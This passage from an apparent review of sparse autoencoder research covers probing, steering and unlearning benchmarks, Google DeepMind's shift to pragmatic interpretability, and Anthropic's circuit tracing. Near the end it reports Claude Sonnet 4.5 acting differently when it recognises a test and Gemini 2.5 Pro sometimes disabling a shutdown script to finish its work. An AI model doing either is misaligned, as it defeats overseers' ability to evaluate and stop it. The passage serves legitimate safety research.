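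The team also tested eight SAE designs, from the original of October 2023 to Matryoshka in December 2024. Newer designs tended to produce slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Anthropic's classifiers and a better baseline

Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They asked readers to treat the work like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting.

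They trained on prompts written by a language model, then tested on several other sets. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, the classifier based on latents had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for one based on the original activations. On their "human" dataset, the classifier based on the original activations did slightly better.

The advantage depended on how the researchers combined the tokens in a prompt. They got their best results on the artificial prompts when they used each latent's highest value across the prompt (max-pooling) instead of its value on the last token. They also trained the SAEs on extra biology text, which improved most of the results.

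Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. Anthropic had max-pooled the original activations too, taking the highest value of each number separately. That makes sense for latents, which may each stand for a concept, but much less for numbers with no individual meaning. A fairer baseline can learn which tokens to look at:

score = Σₜ wₜ (v · xₜ), where the weights wₜ are the softmax of q · xₜ

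Here xₜ is the activation for token t. The probe learns a vector q, which sets how much weight each token gets, and a vector v, which determines what the probe reads from it. The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1. The team called this an attention-pooled probe because attention in a transformer uses a similar calculation.

When both used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used max-pooling and the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention pooling. The pooling experiments covered 60 datasets, so a handful of them account for these changes. Still, most of the apparent gain came from giving the SAE probes the whole text and the baselines only the last token.

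This does not refute Anthropic's result, because the team had no access to Anthropic's data and so couldn't test the better baseline on it. Anthropic's classifier also combined many latents from SAEs trained on extra biology text, so it may have handled translation better than the single "living room" latent did. But Anthropic studied only one task, and when Google DeepMind tried SAE probes on a similar one, detecting harmful intent, the result was negative.

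SAEs seemed to have another advantage, since a person can interpret a classifier built from their latents. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues noticed that their classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit or italic headings, as a sign of harmlessness. These instructions happened to be more common in the harmless training prompts.

They used this to attack the classifiers. They added each of three requests for academic formatting to 300 harmful prompts, and classifiers with and without latents judged almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless. The SAE had therefore revealed a flaw in both kinds of classifier. Inspecting individual numbers in the original activations was again a weak alternative, because the phrases it suggested, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective.

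Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries with SAEs and then repeated them with an ordinary probe. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it mostly responded to full stops and other punctuation. It could do this because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's more often ended in a space. When the team ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation, so they could have found the problem with the dataset without an SAE.

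The second discovery was of apparent labeling errors in CoLA, an established dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Predictions from one latent often differed from the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed did look ungrammatical. Logistic regression also found such sentences. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels were wrong.

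On the sentences with wrong labels, that single latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was much more accurate than logistic regression. On all sentences together, the three were about equally accurate, so the single latent must have done worse than the other two on the correctly labelled sentences.

The team did not deny that SAEs can be convenient. Neuronpedia already has descriptions for many latents. A probe built from several latents can also reveal several separate cues, while an ordinary linear probe has only one direction to inspect.

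### Steering towards a chosen concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also compared SAEs with other methods for detecting concepts and steering models, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. They trained the methods that need labelled data on up to 144 short examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

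In the steering test, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it counts as 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. An answer that just repeats "bridge" might get 2 for the concept, but it scores 0 overall because it isn't fluent. These are the averages over the four layers, with detection measured by AUC:

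| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute and adds a small number of weights to the model. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

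Prompting easily won the steering test, far ahead of SAEs. Most other methods that add a direction to the activations also did badly, and the linear probe's direction steered worse than the SAE's. Difference in means beat the SAE on about 60% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

The SAE did poorly in the detection test largely because it was hard to find the right latent. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its description raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which is about as good as counting words, but the better detector was no better for steering. Wu and colleagues also blamed the automatic descriptions for part of the SAEs' poor performance, since a latent with a wrong description detects something other than the described concept. Wrong descriptions didn't affect the other methods, which learned from examples that matched the descriptions.

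Four months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered an explanation for the steering scores. They argued that some latents mainly detect patterns in the input and others mainly affect the output, and that the same latent rarely does both well. A description based on the text that activates a latent would then be a poor guide to steering. They measured a latent's effect on the output as follows:

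1. Use the latent's decoder column to calculate which 20 tokens it should promote most.
2. Give the model the neutral text "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly.
3. Take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. Multiply its probability p by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

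V is so large that the weight is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly how much probability the latent adds to its best token. One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" but had an output score of only 0.000005. Amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent in layer 22 that promoted words for hair scored 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

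Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents above a chosen output score. The other rows in the table are the results from AxBench:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
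| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that comparison uses the original AxBench figures. Their own run without the filter scored much higher than those figures, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the language model's ratings vary. Compared with that run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

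The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the averages for the other methods include all of them. So some latents steer about as well as directions learned from labelled examples, and a test that takes little compute can find them, but this doesn't help if you need a concept whose latent fails the test.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose SAE latents by matching them to the tags that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the AxBench concepts, so the tags may have been easier.

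Selecting latents by output score added little in their experiments, which makes it less clear why some latents steer better than others. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour doesn't give the best steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a latent means than for controlling a product.

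### Making a model answer in another language

AxBench used only English. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) provides a test of whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and any question can go with any target language. The score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is, and runs from 0 to 100. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

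| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means on the residual stream | 84.5 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompting, instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Prompting, instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference in means on SAE latents | 42.3 |

The direction from the residual stream beat the SAE's direction in all 32 languages. Unlike in AxBench, it also beat prompting on average, though not in every language. For Swahili, it scored 49.8, while the two prompts scored 83.8 and 79.6.

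The gap between the two difference-in-means methods is surprisingly large, because they are closely related. The SAE version takes the average latent values for the target language, z̄₁, and for the source language, z̄₂, and adds a multiple of

W_dec (z̄₁ − z̄₂)

to the activation. This is the difference between the SAE's average reconstructions for the two languages. If the reconstructions were perfect, it would be the same direction as the one from the residual stream.

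Some of the gap may therefore come from information about language in the reconstruction error. The two methods may also have steered at different layers, because SAEs existed for only some of the model's layers and each method's published score comes from its best setting. Someone needs to compare the methods at the same layer before the full difference between 84.5 and 42.3 can count against SAEs.

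### Removing knowledge and blocking regular expressions

Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model without harming the rest. In 2024, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried to do this with SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues describe the method in SAEBench. Researchers find latents that are often active on dangerous biology text but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents is active, they set it to a negative value, which pushes the model's activation away from the concept. They then check whether the model gets biology questions wrong but still answers questions on other subjects correctly.

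According to Kantamneni and colleagues, unlearning with SAEs worked less well than existing unlearning methods. SAEBench's unlearning test can't add much to that result, because it mainly ranks SAEs against one another and Gemma 2 2B scored well enough before unlearning to be tested on only one of the available question sets.

The clearest success in controlling a model came from a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and co-authors, who tried to stop a model from using regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in the code it writes. Switching off latents worked better than the baselines when labelled examples were scarce. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method offered both better control and less damage to the model's other abilities.

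This task suited SAEs because regular expressions are a distinctive kind of text, which a few latents might cover well, and because scarce examples put methods that learn from labels at a disadvantage. Scarce data gave SAEs no overall advantage in the probing tests, but those tests measured detection, and a method that detects a concept well may not be able to control it. The result is good evidence that SAEs can beat simpler methods on a practical task, though one task can't show how often they would.

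### Shared authors and shared SAEs

Several of these studies share authors, so their results shouldn't count as findings from independent teams. Farrell, Lau and Conmy are all SAEBench authors, and Karvonen led both SAEBench and the study of regular expressions. Neel Nanda was a senior author of both SAEBench and the probing study, and both projects were part of MATS.

The overlap doesn't suggest a bias against SAEs, because many of these people had built them. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who also co-wrote the probing study, had helped develop Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Some defenders also had a stake in SAEs, including Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, who argued that SAEs are good for steering and had earlier worked with Marks on the circuits made of latents.

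AxBench is more independent. Most of its authors were at Stanford University, and they thanked Nanda only for suggestions on selecting latents. CLaS-Bench came from another group of institutions, led by Saarland University and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

The main probing results, AxBench and both replies to it all relied on the same set of SAEs, Gemma Scope, so a weakness in that set could affect all of them. The probing team's repeat on Llama and the language test used other SAEs, which makes it less likely that Gemma Scope alone explains the poor results.

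## Google DeepMind's negative result and change of priorities

Few groups had put more effort into SAEs than Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

Almost all the experiments in the update were about SAEs. In one, the researchers kept a trained SAE's decoder, discarded its encoder, and searched for the best few latents for each activation. SAEs trained with a high L0 had better dictionaries than those trained with a low L0, even when the search could use only a few latents. In another experiment, ghost gradients did worse than resampling until the researchers scaled the extra loss by the share of latents that were dead. The closest they came to a practical test was rebuilding some existing steering vectors from SAE latents, which improved steering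 in some cases but not others.

By February 2025, Neel Nanda had become less enthusiastic about SAEs. In his call for applications to the summer round of MATS, he wrote that he had been "predominantly interested" in SAE projects in previous rounds. He still thought SAEs were cool and would supervise work on them, but he considered them unlikely to be a silver bullet. His list of suggested topics put SAEs second, after models that reason at length before answering.

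He wanted SAE projects to measure the method's flaws, fix them, or compare SAEs carefully with baselines. His view of the comparisons so far was "not really" for probing and unlearning, and "kinda!" for steering. He also suggested checking whether superposition, the hypothesis behind the original case for SAEs, is real. Anyone hoping to enter the field through his MATS group now had good reason to propose something else.

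### Detecting harmful requests in new disguises

A month later, eight members of the team published their own test in an informal post. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as spotting a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that other people cared about, that they could score objectively, and where SAEs might have an edge. Even if SAEs didn't beat a good baseline, coming close to it while working differently would have been enough to justify improving them.

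The team chose to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, and to test the detectors on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A dense probe can easily pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A sparse probe should have to rely on the most important concepts, which should still work when the prompts change. The team therefore expected dense probes to do at least as well as sparse probes on familiar data, but worse on OOD data.

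Each label depended on what the user wanted. A harmful request stayed harmful even if it came with a successful jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. It also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only for the number of words in the text. The OOD set used different sources and different tricks:

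| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench, a set of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four types | Two other types |
| Harmless versions | Count the words, or ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals, or find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

Where the tricks varied in strength, the weaker ones went into the training data, which made the OOD test harder. The experiment then had five steps:

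1. Run the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on each prompt and save the activations at layer 20, where probes were most reliable.
2. Combine the tokens by taking the highest value across the prompt. Reading only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well.
3. Train a dense linear probe on the activations as the baseline.
4. Encode the activations with an SAE, and train probes on a single latent or on between 2 and 50 latents.
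5. Train another dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions, to see whether the SAE had kept the necessary information.

For probes with several latents, choosing the latents by the difference in their average values worked about as well as choosing them by regression with a sparsity penalty.

The early results were disappointing, and the team wondered whether its SAEs were the cause. It had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, so the team used the fine-tuned SAEs, which were quicker to make. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning, or adding prompts from the probing data, made no clear difference.

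### Nearly perfect dense probes

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Single-latent probes were generally much worse and couldn't fit even the training data, although the best one from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases. Probes with more latents were almost perfect on in-distribution prompts but clearly worse than the dense probe on the OOD data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

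Smith and colleagues give two figures for how many latents a probe needed. In their summary, it took about 20 to fit the training data, but in their detailed results, 5 or more closed most of the gap with the dense probe. They don't explain the difference, which may reflect different standards for a good fit. Either way, the sparse probes did worse on new data.

The probes trained on reconstructions could use everything in the SAE's output, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain their losses. The table shows how much worse they did than probes on the original activations:

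| SAE | Training | In-distribution test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUC, like the other results, the OOD score fell from about 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe would then rank about 1 in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, instead of 1 in 1,000. With the original SAE, the score fell about 27 times as much on OOD data as on familiar data. The reconstruction seems to have kept enough cues to separate the familiar prompts but lost some of the cues that also work on unfamiliar ones.

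The experiment covered one task at one layer of one model, and the dense probe was so accurate that SAEs had almost no room to beat it. But the team would have accepted SAEs that came close to the dense probe's performance, and they did not. Apollo Research had recently found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the failure. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even perfect latents wouldn't give a good sparse probe. The concepts might be simple, but the SAE might distort them or leave some out of its dictionary. Finally, an SAE can represent a misleading cue just as well as a genuine one, so making a probe sparse doesn't necessarily favor the genuine cue.

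The DeepMind team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Better training might fix distorted or missing latents, but it wouldn't help if harmful intent can't be broken down into a few concepts. The team also said they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data.

### Finding faults in the data

Before the main experiment, the SAEs helped the team spot an accidental difference between its harmful and harmless prompts. One of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The groups also differed by accident in other formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before training the probes it compared.

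Cleaning the data probably helped the dense probes. A dense probe trained on the original data could have learned to look for question marks and then failed when harmful prompts contained them too. The team acknowledged that the cleaning had slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. It gave no results for a dense probe trained on the uncleaned data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Someone might have found the problem without an SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws with an ordinary probe. But the team wasn't sure it would have noticed using only linear probes. Because the flaw is in the data, researchers can also look for it with an SAE for a small open model, even if they plan to train the classifier on a larger model that has no SAE.

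### Latents that are active too often

The post also included unfinished work on the very active, hard-to-interpret latents found in JumpReLU SAEs. Researchers usually judge a dictionary by the average interpretability score of its latents, counting each one equally. A few very active latents barely affect this average, even though they may make up much of what you see when you look at a typical token. Callum McDougall, one of the team, recommended weighting each latent's score sᵢ by fᵢ, the share of tokens on which it is active:

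weighted score = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Suppose a dictionary has 990 latents that score 0.9 for interpretability and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 10 that score 0.1 and are each active on 20%. The ordinary average score is 0.89. But on a typical token, about one high-scoring latent and two low-scoring ones are active, so the average weighted by how often each latent is active is only 0.36.

JumpReLU SAEs can develop such latents because their penalty depends only on the average number of active latents. Two latents that are active on 1% and 39% of tokens incur the same penalty as two that are each active on 20%. The team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

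penalty = λ Σ fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

For a latent with a frequency well below f₀, the new penalty is almost the same as the old one. Above f₀, it rises much faster. With f₀ at 10%, the penalty is 1.92λ for the uneven pair and 1.2λ for the even pair, whereas it was 0.4λ for both before.

The new penalty removed most of the very active latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. The weighted scores were usually better than for ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs did best when few latents were active. The team wasn't sure this was progress, because the penalty might only split one obscure latent into several rarer ones that are just as obscure. A reader pointed out that some very active latents might together describe a feature with several dimensions, and breaking them up would then make the SAE less faithful to the model. One of the researchers replied that the team would probably have checked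 this if it had been continuing with SAEs.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They no longer expected that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand. They thought SAEs and related methods, including transcoders and crosscoders, were unlikely to bring a major advance soon and might never do so. They also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

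The DeepMind team said that SAEs weren't useless and that other researchers shouldn't all stop working on them. They planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several, mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour. They would consider returning to SAE research if someone made real progress on its main problems, or if they found an important project that looked feasible. In the meantime, they would study how training changes a model, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason before answering.

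The DeepMind team called its own experiment "disheartening" but said that result alone wouldn't have changed its plans. It also relied on negative results from Kantamneni et al. on probing, Farrell et al. on unlearning and Wu et al. on steering, and on known flaws such as feature absorption. Successes against proper baselines were rare and mostly involved simple concepts, such as regular expressions. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

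That argument is stronger than any single experiment, but its parts aren't fully independent, because members of the team had also worked on the probing and unlearning studies. The argument also depends on whether researchers had chosen tasks that suited SAEs, which the team admitted was hard to judge.

Smith and colleagues recommended that people who continued working on SAEs spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They suggested picking a known flaw, finding its cause, and showing that a change fixes it, as they thought Matryoshka SAEs had largely done for absorption. They were also interested in training SAEs with much less compute, even if the SAEs were somewhat worse. They were surprised by how well the dense probes had done and expected them to be immediately useful as low-compute monitors for unsafe behaviour.

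### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

Samuel Marks thought the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. In an exchange on X that he later copied to LessWrong, he argued that a probe on a few latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe even if the SAE had split the activations perfectly into human concepts. In his view, the team had tested a question about classification, namely whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He had never seen strong reasons to expect that they would.

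Even a perfect SAE could lose this comparison. If a judgement of harm depends a little on each of 200 concepts, a probe limited to 20 latents will miss most of them. A perfect SAE would also contain a latent for question marks, which might be selected for the probe if it separated the training examples well.

But this objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions. If an SAE left nothing out, its reconstruction would match the original activation, and a dense probe would do equally well on both. On the OOD data, dense probes scored 0.039 and 0.048 lower on the team's SAE reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAEs were missing or distorting something useful.

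Nanda replied that the experiment was only one reason for his change of mind, along with the other failed tests, the flaws in SAEs, and the shortage of convincing successes. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had been slightly worse than dense ones. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent wasn't a single concept in the model. He argued that if the case for SAEs was that they were useful, they should work on tasks like this one. He agreed that researchers could choose better tasks and asked for suggestions.

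Marks accepted much of this but thought Nanda was drawing some wrong conclusions from it. In his view, poor reconstructions are a reason to think less of SAEs, but when a simple classifier solves the task and nobody needs to look inside it, that counts against interpretability as a whole. Conmy said he had become more doubtful about interpretability in general, and that SAEs were still doing poorly given the effort put into them.

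Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the probe may use, as in SHIFT, his method for removing a misleading cue from a classifier. The team chose the latents for its sparse probes by statistics alone, so it made no use of people's ability to understand the latents.

On LessWrong, Rajamanoharan compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Clustering can give you a useful first impression, but it leaves things out and draws boundaries in odd places. He wrote that a method trained on labelled examples will probably work better once you know what you're looking for. He wasn't sure that SAEs were even the best source of ideas, since other methods don't need access to a model's internals or compute-heavy training first.

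Marks largely agreed, and said he had been using SAEs this way all along. He had believed for some time that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. But he now realised that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, and he thought those people needed to lower their expectations.

They still disagreed about the purpose of interpretability. Marks thought only about 35% of its expected value lay in discovering unanticipated problems. He thought more lay in problems like the one SHIFT was meant for, where nobody can collect data that separates the right cue from the wrong one.

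Another reader suggested that the SAE may have found the model's own representation of harmful intent, and that this differs slightly from the definition behind the labels. A probe based on it would then score lower than a dense probe on those labels, but might predict the model's behaviour better. The reader proposed testing this by predicting behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse, instead of human-chosen labels. The March experiment can't rule out this possibility, because all its scores depend on those labels.

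### The pragmatic programme of December 2025

By the end of the year, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced that the team was no longer pursuing the larger goal behind SAEs, which was to work out completely how neural networks compute their outputs. The team would instead work on specific problems in making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, using whatever methods worked best. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

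The team gave two main reasons for the change. First, progress towards fully understanding models had been disappointing, and SAEs still left large reconstruction errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Second, models had begun to do things that safety researchers had only imagined, such as behaving differently when they recognise a test. Many existing interpretability methods also worked poorly on large models that write out long chains of reasoning and act on their own.

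Under the new approach, a project begins with a long-term goal, which the team calls a North Star. Researchers can't yet study future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that would show progress towards the goal. If success on the task wouldn't convince them they were closer to the goal, they should pick another. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, steering or training a probe, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

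The team's main example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to zero, partly because it had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. A year earlier, the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

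The direction might also have carried ideas related to misbehaviour, which would have affected this result by making the model act worse. Google DeepMind considered this unlikely but mentioned it as something to check.

In another case, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. They stopped there and did not examine the model's internals.

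Looking back on 2024, the team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs. It had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity, and six months after Anthropic's one-layer study it still knew little about whether SAEs could make activations easy to understand. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team had learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

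The team still thought SAEs were good at finding things nobody was looking for. MATS scholars studying false answers with SAEs had found latents that seemed to show whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question. The team also mentioned a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs were better than other methods at detecting personal information, though not on English text alone. Three weeks later, the team announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public set of SAEs.

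The programme's advice for newcomers was very different from the advice of early 2024. Bloom had suggested starter projects on GPT-2 small, but the team now warned that tiny models have quirks that may not carry over to powerful ones. It said researchers could have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models than SAEs, because fewer people had studied reasoning models. It suggested spending about two weeks exploring an idea before looking for a proxy task to test it on. Simple methods, which need less computing power, also suited people outside large companies.

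### Objections to the programme

Several critics thought that this approach would discourage important discoveries. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before working them out, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. Bau (2025) made a similar case at an interpretability workshop, in *In Defense of Curiosity*, using Galileo as an example. Galileo's improved telescope impressed the Venetian senate because it could pick out distant ships, but he found Jupiter's moons by pointing it at the sky, where it had no practical use.

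A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to settle a long-running argument about the heavens. Bau agreed and changed his text. The revised story is closer to the DeepMind team's position, which allows exploration as long as the researcher then tests the idea. The team also agreed that some people should do basic science, though its members disagreed about how many. It argued only that the field already had too much basic science, because researchers enjoy it. The team gave no count to support this, and admitted that it was hard to tell how crowded the most ambitious work was.

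Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's 2024 SAE paper, defended the goal that DeepMind had dropped. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argued that knowing why a safety method works gives you a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from today's. He also argued that progress on ambitious work can be measured, for example by replacing a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features and checking whether the model still works. Every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests he knew of, so there was plenty of room to improve.

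A well-known 2022 explanation of a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. As evidence of progress, Gao pointed out that his team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team had trained new models specifically to be easy to understand, and he could only guess that the technique would extend to existing models.

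One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that if the ambitious approach settled for good but incomplete explanations, it would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* took a middle position, arguing that each side was right about something important but had also missed something.

Other objections concerned the proxy tasks. A sympathetic review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, warned that the harder you optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to drift away from the real goal. The team had itself given the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions of lying, which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* made the related complaint that interpretability methods carry extra overhead and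 must compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever wins that competition, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

The team replied that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal had to find it. Correctly predicting how a change to the model will affect its behaviour would also count. This answers the complaint only if researchers choose such tasks, which are harder to design and score than a classification benchmark.

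Another commenter questioned whether the results of today's comparisons would apply to future models. One easy way to get a model to reveal a secret is to write the first few words of its answer and let it continue. This works well now, but a more capable model may learn to notice the trick, and a method that reads activations might then do better. The commenter suggested testing this in advance by teaching a current model to recognise the trick. Nanda's team was open to tests designed around a specific worry like this, but preferred to study problems that had already appeared in real models.

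## What became of the work and the researchers after March 2025

Researchers kept publishing about SAEs after Google DeepMind's announcement. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues included 53 studies from all of 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to October. These counts don't suggest a decline in SAE papers, though they don't measure growth either.

The mix of subjects did change. These are the survey's counts by main topic:

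| Main topic | 2025 | 2026, to October |
|---|---|---|
| Designing dictionaries | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for explaining and testing latents | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 6 | 9 |
| Speech, images and other media | 1 | 11 |
| Linguistic structure, retrieval and text analysis | 15 | 11 |

Speech, images and other media account for 10 of the 13 extra studies. Without them, the total rose only from 52 to 55. The share of studies mainly about designing dictionaries fell from 23% to 15%. Google DeepMind had advised people to spend less effort on improving reconstruction and sparsity, but the counts can't show whether this had any effect.

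### Circuit tracing

On 27 March 2025, in the same month as Google DeepMind's negative result, Anthropic published two papers on tracing how a model computes its answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest commercial model.

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of the neurons in every layer. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the neuron outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

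ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where a₁ holds the latent values at layer 1 and W₁→ℓ is the decoder from layer 1 to layer ℓ. If a concept matters in ten layers, one latent can represent it throughout, where separate transcoders might need ten similar latents. This makes the resulting circuits much simpler. The sparsity penalty is a tanh function, the kind that Anthropic had given up on for SAEs in early 2024. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents.

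The team first tested how well the latents could stand in for all the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model. The altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because the team used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. But it also means that the altered model often can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a separate graph for each prompt:

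1. Run the original model on the prompt and fix its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
2. Replace the neurons with latents, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. The output now matches the original exactly.
3. Draw a node for each active latent, prompt token, error term and likely output.
4. Connect the nodes. The strength of a connection is the value of the first latent multiplied by its weight on the second.
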